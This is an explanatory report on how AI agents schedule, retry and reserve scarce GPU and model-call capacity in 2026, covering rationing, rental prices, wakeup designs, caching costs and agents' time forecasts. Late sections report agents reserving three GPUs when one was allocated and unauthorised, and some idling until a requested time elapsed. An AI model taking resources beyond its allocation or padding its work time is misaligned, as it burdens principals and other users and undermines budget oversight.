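# How AI agents schedule, retry and reserve scarce computing capacity

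## What is scarce, and which decisions an agent can make about it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the tool calls, keeps a record of the work and starts or stops the loop. Each turn of the loop requires a call to the model, which usually runs on its vendor's machines. Tasks such as training another model or processing a large dataset often need additional machines. Both kinds of capacity were scarce through much of 2026. When capacity runs short, agents increasingly decide for themselves whether to wait, try again, ask for less or pay more on behalf of the person or organisation they act for, called the principal.

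In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent at 10 p.m. to train a small language model and have the results ready by 9 a.m. The job needs a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) for six hours, or 48 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. While the agent is writing the training code, the model provider rejects one of its calls because the account has used up that minute's allowance of tokens, the short words or pieces of longer ones in which models read and write text. The agent then finishes the code and submits the job to the laboratory's own cluster, where every GPU is busy. The cluster's software estimates a 4 a.m. start, so the job would end at 10 a.m., an hour late. A cloud company has a server available immediately, but the researcher has capped the night's spending at $150.

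Retrying after a moment works for the provider's limit, which clears within the minute. It doesn't help with the queue, which moves only when other people's jobs end, or with the spending cap, which will stay where it is all night unless the researcher wakes up and raises it. The agent receives all of these messages as text in a tool result, so it could easily respond to each one by retrying.

### Three kinds of capacity

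Model-call capacity is the number of requests and tokens per minute that a provider will process for an account. Many customers share the same machines, so the provider limits how fast each one can send work, and an account usually cannot save unused capacity for later. Agents use up this capacity faster than people chatting do, because they make many calls in a row without the pauses people take to read the answers.

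Accelerator time, meaning time on GPUs and similar chips, is usually measured in GPU-hours. A scheduler must also account for how many GPUs a job needs at once and when it must finish. Eight GPUs for six hours and one GPU for 48 hours both total 48 GPU-hours, but a deadline can rule out the second, and a job that needs eight GPUs at once cannot start on seven.

The remaining scarce resource is the services that all users of a cluster share, which are easy to overlook because nobody sells them separately. A batch scheduler, such as Slurm, queues jobs and starts them when the resources they requested become free. A login machine is where users connect to the cluster, edit their files and submit jobs. A file system holds everyone's data. An agent that queries the scheduler about its job every second, or opens a million small files, can slow the whole cluster without using one GPU-hour.

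An agent's load on an ordinary machine can depend more on its framework (the ready-made harness it runs in) than on its task. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) tested ten frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks, using a dedicated server that called a remote model. The agents spent between about 47% and 78% of their running time waiting for the model. Processor use came in short bursts between the waits, while memory often stayed occupied throughout. The choice of framework explained about 53% of the variance in peak memory, and the task only about 4%. MetaGPT launched 117 programs per tool call, while CAMEL launched three. The study covers only coding work on a single server, and it did not measure login machines. Still, it gives administrators good reason not to infer an agent's load from a description of its task.

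### How owners ration it

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time, and the provider enforces it by refusing the excess. A quota caps how much an account may hold or consume in total, for instance sixteen GPUs at once or a fixed number of tokens a week. A quota does not guarantee capacity, though people often assume it does. An account with a quota of sixteen GPUs gets none while the cluster is full. A queue accepts requests and holds them until capacity is available, in an order that may depend on priority as well as arrival time. A reservation sets capacity aside for one holder over a stated period, and the holder normally pays for it even when it is idle. Sellers can also raise the price until some buyers drop out. A spending cap like the researcher's differs from these mechanisms because the principal imposes it on the agent, regardless of what the seller has available.

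Commercial plans mix these devices. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, around the start of December 2026 subscribers to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus drew on one five-hour allowance for both ordinary chat and Codex, the company's coding agent. Once it ran out, they could buy $4 of credits, move from the $20 monthly plan to one at $200, or take the work to another provider. The plan combines a quota with a charge for exceeding it, so what looks like a technical refusal becomes a question about money. The subscriber in the article could not tell how long $4 of credits would last, and an agent in the same position would not know either.

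Most shared services lack such devices. A login machine may have only the site's usage rules and an administrator who notices slowdowns to protect it.

### Four decisions and who holds them

An agent short of capacity may make up to four decisions: when to run, whether to retry after a refusal, how much to request, and whether to commit money or reserve capacity in advance. The principal can keep each decision or delegate it to some degree. Under full human control, the principal makes every choice and the agent at most carries it out. Under approval, the agent proposes a particular step and waits for the principal to approve it. With preset limits, the agent acts freely within bounds the principal set beforehand and stops when it reaches them. Under full delegation, the agent decides and the principal learns of the choice afterwards.

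| Decision | Full human control | Approval | Preset limits | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to run | The researcher starts the job | The agent proposes a start time and the researcher confirms it | The agent picks any time between ten and nine | The agent picks the time and may postpone the job |
| Whether to try again | The agent stops at a refusal and the researcher resubmits | The agent reports the refusal and asks before another attempt | The agent makes up to, say, five attempts | The agent decides how often and for how long |
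| How much to request | The researcher writes the request | The agent drafts it and the researcher checks it | The agent chooses, up to eight GPUs for six hours | The agent chooses, up to whatever the account allows |
| Whether to spend or reserve | The researcher rents the server | The agent finds an offer and the researcher accepts it | The agent spends up to $150 and signs nothing that outlasts the night | The agent buys and reserves on the researcher's account |

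A principal can choose a different column for each decision. The researcher might let the agent choose when to run, cap its attempts, and make every purchase herself. But the decisions affect one another. Suppose the agent can retry freely and rents its GPUs by the hour. A run that crashes after five hours has already used 40 GPU-hours, and repeating those hours costs the same amount again without any new decision to buy. A limit on the night's total spending would catch this repeated cost, which a limit on each purchase would miss.

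If an agent has to ask for approval at night, a free server may be gone by the time the researcher wakes up and answers. But an agent that waits when it should have acted loses some hours, while one that signs a reservation it shouldn't have leaves its principal paying for the whole term. How much weight each risk deserves depends on how tight the market is and what terms sellers demand.

### The shortage in 2026

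Model calls were the first resource to run short publicly. *The AI industry is running out of compute*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in April 2026, put the uptime of the programming interface to Anthropic's model Claude at 98.95% over the 90 days to 8 April. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99% uptime that established cloud companies usually maintain. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that month that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and that compute was a constraint across the industry. One of its remedies was to offer customers double usage outside peak hours for a time, which bears directly on when an agent should run. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant Copilot on 10 April, citing rapid growth, high concurrency and intensive use.

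Large customers were not exempt. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in June that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta had told its staff to conserve tokens. Google rations its own researchers too. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story from the autumn, reports that a senior researcher's team lost part of its allocation to another project and that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process.

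Reports from December are weaker evidence. In TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*, a subscriber to the larger of two Google AI Ultra plans calculated from their own measurements that the weekly allowance had fallen from about 2,200 units to 1,300 on 1 December. Google had not confirmed the figures, and promotional discounts had ended the day before, so the drop may not have been caused by a shortage of machines.

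The clearest sign that GPUs are scarce is that buyers with money sometimes can't get them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand rental of Nvidia's H100 chip as sold out in February, March and April 2026. But the research firm's composite price for the chip stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 per GPU-hour from July 2025 to March 2026, so an agent watching only that price would have missed the shortage. In a Chinese case from September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a would-be renter offered 100,000 yuan per server per month for three months, about 15% above the highest rent in the organisation's index for the region, and found nothing to rent.

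Hindustan Times reports that cloud companies that once rented clusters without long commitments now want multiyear contracts, often with upfront payments as high as 30% and sometimes with a guarantor. One start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months could not find a suitable contract. The largest buyers commit furthest ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's prospectus lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments as of 30 September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

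The Wall Street Journal attributes the shortage to the growth of agents, but the price data are not enough to confirm or rule this out. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an October article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that the published statistics do not separate autonomous agents from other corporate uses and omit the supply of chips, data centres and electricity.

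Prices need careful reading because every index measures something different. That October article reports rises since January of 143% for Nvidia's H200, 111% for the newer B200 and 54% for the H100, all from the data firm Ornn via the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the same sources but gives 160%, 120% and 35%. It also mentions a range of 9% to 143%, but describes it as the gap between actual rents and a depreciation schedule, so one of the articles may have confused two comparisons. In both, the H200 and B200 rose far more than the H100.

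Reported rental prices vary as much as their growth rates. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies with the median of 36 advertised rates, which was 29% higher. The latest dated figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which calls its prices "implied" and does not name the index behind them. The research site AIMultiple publishes median on-demand prices for November, most likely in 2026, judging by their level.

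| Date | Source and measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis, composite of spot and contract prices | $2.80 | | | |
| Mid-October 2026 | EconoTimes, transaction index | $2.74 | | | |
| 12–18 October 2026 | EconoTimes, median advertised rate | $3.53 | | | |
| 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes, implied price, index unnamed | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |
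| November, probably 2026 | AIMultiple, median on-demand price | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 | $9.32 |

*US dollars per GPU-hour.*

SemiAnalysis has a separate index for one-year H100 contracts, and its figures, cited by Hindustan Times, show that the price rose 60% in a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the firm builds the index by surveying buyers and sellers and checking their answers against transactions, some of which it helps arrange. This gives the firm unusually good information but also a stake in the market. Buyers still lack an agreed reference price. S&P Global Energy has only just begun daily assessments for four GPU models, with separate figures for on-demand capacity and for interruptible capacity, which the seller can take back. It scheduled its first weekly market report for 4 December 2026.

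These price differences determine whether the researcher's agent may rent the server. Its 48 GPU-hours on H100s would cost about $132 at October's transaction price and $142 at the implied price of late November, both within the $150 cap. They would cost $169 at October's advertised median and $188 at AIMultiple's. An agent that checks the cap against an index may therefore conclude that it can rent the server when the actual offer is too expensive, so it should check the seller's quote for the whole job instead. The same number of GPU-hours on B200s, at $9.52 each, would cost $457, though a faster chip should need fewer of them.

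## Choosing when to run and when to wait

If the researcher's agent leaves its job in the cluster's queue, it has nothing useful to do until the job starts, fails or finishes. The job takes six hours and the results are due at 9 a.m., so it must start by 3 a.m. The agent should act again when the job's status changes, or shortly before 3 a.m. if the job is still queued, so that there is time to try something else. Whether it does depends largely on the harness, because a language model does not run between calls.

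Waiting can also be the right choice when an agent could take capacity that someone else needs more. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that notices at 9 p.m., while the user's main experiments are running, that a project still lacks some experiments and a summary. The agent puts off the missing work until the user is asleep and a GPU is free. This example illustrates a design principle and is not a measured result.

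### How a stopped model starts again

A turn ends when the model replies without a tool call. The harness then saves the conversation and stops calling the model, so the model uses no tokens while it waits. Restarting the model is called a wakeup, and it requires a trigger. When the trigger fires, the harness adds a short message to the saved conversation, such as an instruction to check on a job, and sends the text to the model. The model uses a tool to check the job's status, then either acts or goes back to waiting.

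Four types of trigger commonly lead the harness to call the model. With a fixed timer, a person sets an interval and the harness calls the model every time it elapses, whether or not anything has changed. With a self-set timer, the model sets the next delay before ending its turn. An outside event is a message from another system, such as a build server's report of a failed test. A watcher is an ordinary program that repeatedly tests a condition and has the harness call the model only when it holds. A watcher may check as often as a timer would call the model, but its checks use a little processor time and no tokens.

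*SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor changing web pages, compares an agent that sleeps for fixed intervals with one that resumes when a condition is met. It measures reaction time and resource use as well as task completion, because an agent that checks more often reacts sooner but uses more resources.

### Loops that set their own pace

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /loop command that repeats an instruction while a session stays open. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes two ways to time the repeats. If the user gives an interval, the harness converts it into a cron expression, the notation Unix systems use for recurring times. Otherwise, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each pass, based on what it just observed. It waits briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. The harness prints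 the delay and the model's reason, so the user can spot a poor choice early.

The model ends the loop by calling the ScheduleWakeup tool with its stop option, which cancels the pending wakeup. The user can do the same by pressing Escape while the loop waits. If the model finishes a pass without stopping the loop or setting a new time, the harness schedules one fallback wakeup about 20 minutes later. If the model doesn't set a new time after that wakeup either, the loop ends. Loops of both kinds expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run.

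If every session ran its tasks exactly on schedule, many would call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. Claude Code therefore shifts the start times, a technique called jitter. Under Anthropic's rules, most recurring tasks start late, by up to half the interval between runs or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter. A one-off task set for the hour or half hour runs up to 90 seconds early, and a self-paced wakeup set for those times can also run a little early. One-off tasks set for any other minute are not shifted.

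Under these rules, an hourly check might run at 3:30 a.m. instead of 3:00, too late for the researcher's six-hour job to finish by nine. A one-time wakeup set for 2:47 would run on time if the session was still open and idle.

In some sessions the model can use the Monitor tool instead of timers. It runs a script in the background and passes each new line of the script's output to the model. Anthropic says this is often more responsive than a loop and uses fewer tokens.

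Hermes Agent, from the AI developer Nous Research, has a similar command but leaves the choice of delay to the harness. According to Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, a self-paced loop starts with a one-minute interval. While the agent's replies stay the same, the harness doubles the interval to two, four and eight minutes, then caps it at 15. When a reply changes, the interval returns to one minute. The harness compares short digests of the replies, ignoring timestamps, so the comparison needs no extra model call.

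The rule takes little computation, but it works only if the model words its replies consistently. An agent that reports "epoch 3 of 40" and then "epoch 4 of 40" has changed its reply, so the loop returns to one-minute checks even though nobody needs to act. Hermes also pauses a loop after 100 wakeups by default. At one wakeup a minute, a loop monitoring a six-hour job would pause after about 100 minutes, with more than four hours left. The user can raise the cap, set a longer fixed interval, or tell the agent to repeat the same reply until the job ends.

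### Three designs compared over simulated weeks

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, tested how the choice of trigger affects an agent's work. They replayed real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March to June 2026 on a simulated clock, and gave agents eight tasks lasting two weeks to two months. In the sleep design, the model sets a delay and the harness calls it again when the delay ends. In the watcher design, the model writes a Python program that waits and then returns control. In the scheduled design, the model is called on a fixed timetable and can add its own triggers.

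All eight models were cheap enough to run for simulated weeks. They were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives mean scores for three of them, in the order sleep / watcher / scheduled.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a market move before it starts | 11.2 / 15.5 / 14.7 | 13.2 / 10.6 / 13.5 | 8.6 / 5.2 / 6.8 |
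| Keep forecasts on 60 questions up to date | 15.0 / 31.7 / 7.0 | 14.1 / −15.1 / −0.1 | −14.1 / −4.3 / −9.4 |
| Recognise from the news that a question is settled | 20.0 / 17.6 / 17.1 | 3.9 / 7.1 / 13.0 | 5.2 / 4.7 / 2.6 |
| Pick Reddit posts that will become popular | 43.3 / 38.2 / 41.9 | 23.9 / 26.3 / 38.7 | 9.2 / 6.4 / 4.2 |
| Deliver a daily digest | 98.9 / 98.9 / 100 | 100 / 97.6 / 100 | 42.4 / 81.7 / 95.6 |
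| Report three prices every hour | 68.2 / 73.9 / 99.4 | 89.6 / 100 / 98.4 | 35.2 / 88.8 / 96.7 |
| Enter company filings through a web form | 10.0 / 76.2 / 61.4 | 64.0 / 74.1 / 85.2 | 7.9 / 21.2 / 1.6 |
| Meet deadlines on a broker's website | 76.2 / 49.4 / 68.3 | 90.0 / 65.5 / 71.7 | 28.6 / 32.0 / 73.8 |

*The last four rows show the percentage of work done correctly and on time. In the forecasting row, 100 is perfect and 0 matches a forecaster who always quotes the average rate of "yes" answers. The other three rows combine the share of events caught with the share of correct claims, on a scale to 100.*

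No design was best on every task. Across all eight models, the scheduled design did better than sleep on the two website tasks. It also made the hourly price reports more consistent. Among the five strongest models, repeated runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 27.5 for sleep. But the researchers set a minimum wakeup frequency for the scheduled design that the agents could not lower, so part of its advantage may come from having a person choose the interval. Waking more often did not always help. In the forecasting task, agents on the schedule woke most often and kept pushing their estimates towards certainty, which produced many confident mistakes.

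Watchers saved the most money where a simple program could handle most of the task. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100 on the daily digest with every design, but its average model cost was $0.27 with a watcher, compared with $4.38 with sleep and $5.73 with the schedule. In the market-warning task, where a watcher might wake the model for every matching headline, Luna's runs cost more on average with a watcher ($7.16) than with sleep ($4.84).

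The sleep design's worst failures came from delays that were far too long. One Claude Haiku agent delivered its daily digest properly for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver all the missed digests on the last day. Agents picking Reddit posts often chose an interval at the start and hardly changed it. One Qwen run with a 12-hour interval scored 5.5, while runs with six-hour intervals scored 38.

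Self-set timers let an agent plan around a known event. In one run, when US employment figures were due, Terra slept until 13:40 and filed a correct prediction a minute before the market moved. Jin and colleagues observed this kind of planning in only four runs of Terra and Luna, none of which used the scheduled design.

Each combination of model and design was tested only three to six times, and differences between repeated runs were the largest source of variation on every task. The results in the table are therefore too uncertain to show which design suits a particular model. None of the tasks involved waiting for a computing job. Watchers may work better for that, because a program can detect the end of a job more easily than it can detect an important news story.

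### Ending the turn once the job is submitted

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design image-recognition models on a shared Slurm cluster for about ten weeks. It submitted around 150 training jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. They required the agent to end its turn immediately after submitting a job and did not allow it to query the scheduler while it waited. A small script monitored the job's log for the end-of-run marker, then sent the agent a new prompt in the same terminal.

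Safdar and Saadeldin introduced the rule because, in early use, the agent sometimes mistook a queued job for a running one and interpreted results that did not yet exist. At other times it submitted a job and ended its turn without waiting for the result. Ending the turn is safe only if something outside the model will start the model again, so the rule needed the script. The researchers also wrapped the scheduler's status command so that it returned only "queued", "running" or "finished".

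Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks. An agent that checked every five minutes during that time would have made about 18,000 checks. At 100,000 tokens per check, it would have used 1.8 billion tokens. The researchers roughly estimate that the whole project used tens of millions. They did not also run the project without the rule, so the study cannot show how much the rule itself saved.

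### What each check costs

An agent that checks a six-hour job every five minutes wakes 72 times. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the conversation each time. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, the checks use 7.2 million input tokens. Waking the agent with a single event when the job completes would use 100,000.

Prompt caching makes the cost difference much smaller. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a text and charges less when the next call starts with the same text. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2.20 per million new input tokens and $0.11 per million tokens read from the cache, including a 10% cloud-service surcharge. At those prices, the 72 checks cost $15.84 without caching and $0.79 if every call finds the text in the cache. The completion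 event costs the full price of $0.22 because a short-lived cache will have expired after six hours.

With a cache that lasts five minutes, checking less often can cost more. Claude Code starts each run of a five-minute task 15 seconds early, before the cache expires. A ten-minute interval halves the number of checks but makes the total ten times as expensive, because the cache has expired by each call and the full price applies. For Sonnet 5.5, only intervals longer than 100 minutes are cheaper than checking every five.

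| Way of waiting for six hours | Wakeups | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes, without caching | 72 | 7.2 million | $15.84 |
| Every five minutes, always cached | 72 | 7.2 million | $0.79 |
| Every ten minutes, cache expired | 36 | 3.6 million | $7.92 |
| Every hour, cache expired | 6 | 0.6 million | $1.32 |
| One completion event, cache expired | 1 | 0.1 million | $0.22 |

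*Calculated from Park and colleagues' prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, without output tokens or the extra charge for writing to the cache.*

The table assumes that the conversation stays the same length, but each check adds to it. If every check adds 500 tokens, the model rereads about 1.3 million tokens of earlier checks over the 72 calls. In the agent sessions that Park and colleagues studied, rereading existing text accounted for up to 73% of the cost, even with caching. Caching also does not reduce the load on the cluster's scheduler, which still has to answer every query.

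A cap on self-started work can limit wasted computing if an agent chooses a poor interval between jobs. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a harness whose agent can create and change its own scheduled jobs. By default, the harness allows 20 self-started cycles and 500,000 tokens per hour. When the agent reaches either limit, the harness skips further jobs until the hourly window moves on.

If cached tokens counted in full, the token limit would allow an agent with a 100,000-token conversation only five wakeups an hour. An agent checking every five minutes would then miss seven of its twelve checks, including one that might have found a failed job. Brady tested the system with a single operator over 23 days, which is too little evidence to recommend these limits for other agents.

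### Failures and their signs

A forgotten loop keeps running after the work it was monitoring has ended. Its signs are a long series of nearly identical "no change" replies, token use when nobody is working, and scheduled tasks for closed projects. A five-minute loop can still run about 2,000 times before the seven-day expiry. With a 100,000-token conversation, those runs would cost about $22 at Sonnet 5.5's cached price, or $444 without caching.

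When an agent misses the event that marks the end of a job, a long time can pass before it acts. A script that watches for the last line of a log can miss the end of a job if the scheduler kills the job before that line is written. In Claude Code, if several scheduled times pass while the agent is busy, the task runs only once afterwards. A self-paced loop in a background session stops if the harness is not running when the next wakeup is due, and Claude Code does not restart background monitors when the user resumes a session.

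A backup timer covers some of these cases. For example, the agent could set one wakeup for half an hour after the job should have ended. If the completion event had already arrived, this would add only one more call. The timer should run on a system that stays up even if the agent's session crashes.

Constant polling shows up as the same status command repeated many times, with large amounts of input and very little output. Caching can keep the bill small despite thousands of unnecessary calls, so administrators can look at the number of requests instead. They can replace the checks with an event or a watcher where the system allows it.

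When many agents wake on the hour, requests and refusals bunch together just after it. Spreading 1,000 hourly tasks evenly over half an hour gives the provider about 33 requests a minute instead of 1,000 at once. Random delays (jitter) added by one harness do not affect agents that use another, so an agent setting its own timer should avoid round times where it can. If the provider still refuses some calls, the agents need to spread out their retries, or those will arrive together too.

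## Estimating how long a job will take and how much to request

Before the researcher's agent can queue its job or rent a server, it must specify how many GPUs it needs and for how long, in this case eight GPUs for six hours. The agent is predicting that the model and its data will fit on eight GPUs and that training will finish within six hours. On a cluster, the duration becomes the job's wall-time limit, after which the scheduler ends the job. On a rented server, the duration determines the bill. At November's implied H100 price, the $150 cap leaves room for only about 21 extra minutes, so a job that takes 6% longer than forecast would reach the cap.

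### What a wrong forecast costs

If the wall-time limit is too low, the scheduler kills the job before it finishes. The agent loses any unsaved work, queues again and uses more GPU time to repeat it while other users wait. A job with too few GPUs may run too slowly to meet the deadline, or it may run out of memory within minutes, and the agent must then decide how much more to request.

If the time limit is too high, the job often waits longer because the scheduler has to find a longer free period for it. A job that ends early releases its GPUs, but by then the scheduler may have held back other jobs that would have fitted. Requesting too many GPUs does more harm than requesting too many hours, because the extra GPUs stay reserved and idle for the whole run while somebody pays for them.

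Underestimating what a job needs mostly hurts the agent's principal, while much of the harm from overestimating falls on other users. An agent told only to finish its own job therefore has a reason to request too much.

### Asking the model for a forecast

The easiest way to estimate how long a job will take is to ask the model to guess. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested such guesses on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to writing software and training small models. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at the highest reasoning setting. Each agent forecast how many minutes it would need for a task. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit, and a timer outside its sandbox measured how long it took.

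The researchers scored each forecast by comparing it with the actual run time and dividing the larger of the two by the smaller. A forecast of 30 minutes for a ten-minute run scores 3, and so does a forecast of ten minutes for a 30-minute run. The geometric mean of these scores gives the typical error, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Forecasting | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
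| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual runtime | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical error, in either direction | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Slope of forecast on runtime | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

*The average ratio is a geometric mean. The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of both times. A slope of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and a slope of 0 that they do not vary with them.*

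The slopes are all close to 1, so the forecasts contain information about which tasks take longer. Sol mainly overestimates by a steady factor, and dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of the error. A constant correction doesn't work for Fable or Astra. Their forecasts are only 30% to 40% too high on average but typically miss by a factor of nearly three, so some must be too high and others too low.

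An average forecast can also look accurate when an agent is poor at predicting individual jobs. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked two older models how long they would need to rebuild various programs from scratch. Both answered roughly an hour and a half for almost every program. Claude Opus 4.8's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its mean forecast of 99 minutes seemed accurate. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecast was four times too high. The slopes relating forecast to actual time were 0.24 and 0.19, so neither model distinguished well between short and long jobs. In a follow-up with newer models, giving the agent the program's documentation and a sandbox to try the program in did not consistently improve the forecasts, and Sol's forecasts grew longer as it received more evidence.

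Older models did worse on much shorter tasks in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026). Garikaparthi gave 68 tasks, such as debugging a function or writing a story, to GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Most replies took between one and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual times. For GPT-4o, the figures were 3.6 and 0.35. The open models tended to guess too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their forecasts showed no significant correlation with it.

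Garikaparthi attributes the errors to the fact that models learn from text how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed, which depends on the hardware, the other users and the network. One of his results supports this. GPT-5's forecasts were 7.8 times too long at minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort, apparently because the extra reasoning brought its runtime closer to the time a person would take.

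A scheduler doesn't need an exact forecast if the model can predict which of two jobs will take longer. On randomly chosen pairs of tasks, where one often took two to four times as long as the other, the models were almost always right. Garikaparthi then picked 26 pairs that were hard to tell apart, and accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing. In 11 of those pairs, the task labelled harder was supposed to finish sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly only twice. He takes this as evidence that the model bases its duration estimates on apparent difficulty. But the sample is small, GPT-4o got about half of the same pairs right, and some of the gaps were under a second. Accuracy on pairs with large gaps probably matters more for scheduling.

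He also tried six tasks with tools, including building a web page and analysing data. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds but had forecast 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o's forecasts ranged from 0.4 to 15 times the actual time, so the paper's summary of "5–10×" errors understates the spread. Four of GPT-4o's runs lasted just over ten minutes, but afterwards it estimated that such runs had taken about 30 seconds.

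These experiments tested agents' forecasts of their own working time, not of jobs on a cluster. An agent's working time depends on how many steps it decides to take. A training job repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, so it should be easier to predict if someone times a step first. If Fable's typical error did carry over to cluster jobs, a job forecast to take six hours could easily take anywhere from 2.3 to 15.6 hours.

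### Telling an agent how long to work

A principal could instead tell the agent how long to work and expect it to comply. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by adding a short instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for the full stated time and do the task as well as it could. Each agent did each task three times with different requested durations, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Most requests were under nine hours, but a few were as long as 60 hours. The agent could run past the requested time until a hidden cutoff, set at twice the longest duration requested for that task.

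| Working for a requested time | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error, in either direction | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in runtime for a request 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. It overran the shortest requested time on 79% of tasks, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. When given the longest requested time, it stopped early on 89% of tasks, typically after using 30% of that time. It followed requests better on open-ended work such as optimisation, where there is always something left to improve. When the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks, Fable ended 1% of its runs on time in Codex and Astra ended 27% on time in Claude Code,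 so most of the gap between Fable and Astra comes from the model rather than the harness.

Astra often finished on time without making full use of the time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of its on-time runs on tasks with tools. In 11, the agent was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and slept until the time was up. For all three agents, the longest request produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

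Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, and every request used the same wording, so other instructions might work better. But a rented server costs as much per hour when the agent is sleeping as when it is working. Having the harness or scheduler enforce a time limit, and allowing the agent to stop early, is therefore better than telling the agent to work for six hours.

### A one-GPU budget spent on three

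An enforced limit can also go wrong if the agent and the software count different things. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents fine-tuned a language model to turn questions into database queries. Each run received one Nvidia A100 GPU and a budget of 43,199 GPU-seconds, one second short of 12 GPU-hours. For every reservation, the software deducted the number of GPUs multiplied by the seconds the agent held them.

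In two runs that Liu and colleagues examined closely, every reservation held three GPUs instead of one. Nobody had authorised the change, and the agents' plans did not include it. The budget still applied as written, but three GPUs use up 43,199 GPU-seconds in about 14,400 seconds, or four hours. An agent that planned twelve hours of training on one GPU would have run out of budget a third of the way through.

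Neither run lasted long enough to reach that point. Each held its GPUs for about an hour and a half, and the two used 37% and 38% of the budget. The records show how many GPUs were reserved but not how many were working, so up to two-thirds of the 4.5 GPU-hours charged to each run could have been wasted. Liu and colleagues do not establish what caused each run to reserve three GPUs.

One agent in the same records reserved far more computing time than it used. It set aside 30,000 GPU-seconds for training, but its pilot and main training together used about 8,400, or 28%. The researchers count the unused budget as a failure too, because the agents could have used it to compare different base models or training methods.

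In a third run, the 12-hour limit applied only to training, but the software mistakenly counted the final evaluation against it too. The evaluation needed about 3,000 seconds and only 1,184 were left, so the agent skipped it.

Software could prevent both mistakes with simple checks. It should reject a reservation whose GPU count differs from the allocation. It should also show the agent how much elapsed time the remaining budget allows at the current number of GPUs, and list the work that counts towards the budget.

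### How steadily agents use the GPUs they hold

An agent can request the right number of GPUs and still leave them idle for much of the session. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) set agents six tasks in building AI systems, such as training a language model from scratch or writing the software that serves one to users. Four of the tasks provided four Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 12 hours. The researchers plotted how many GPUs one agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, was using throughout one run of each task.

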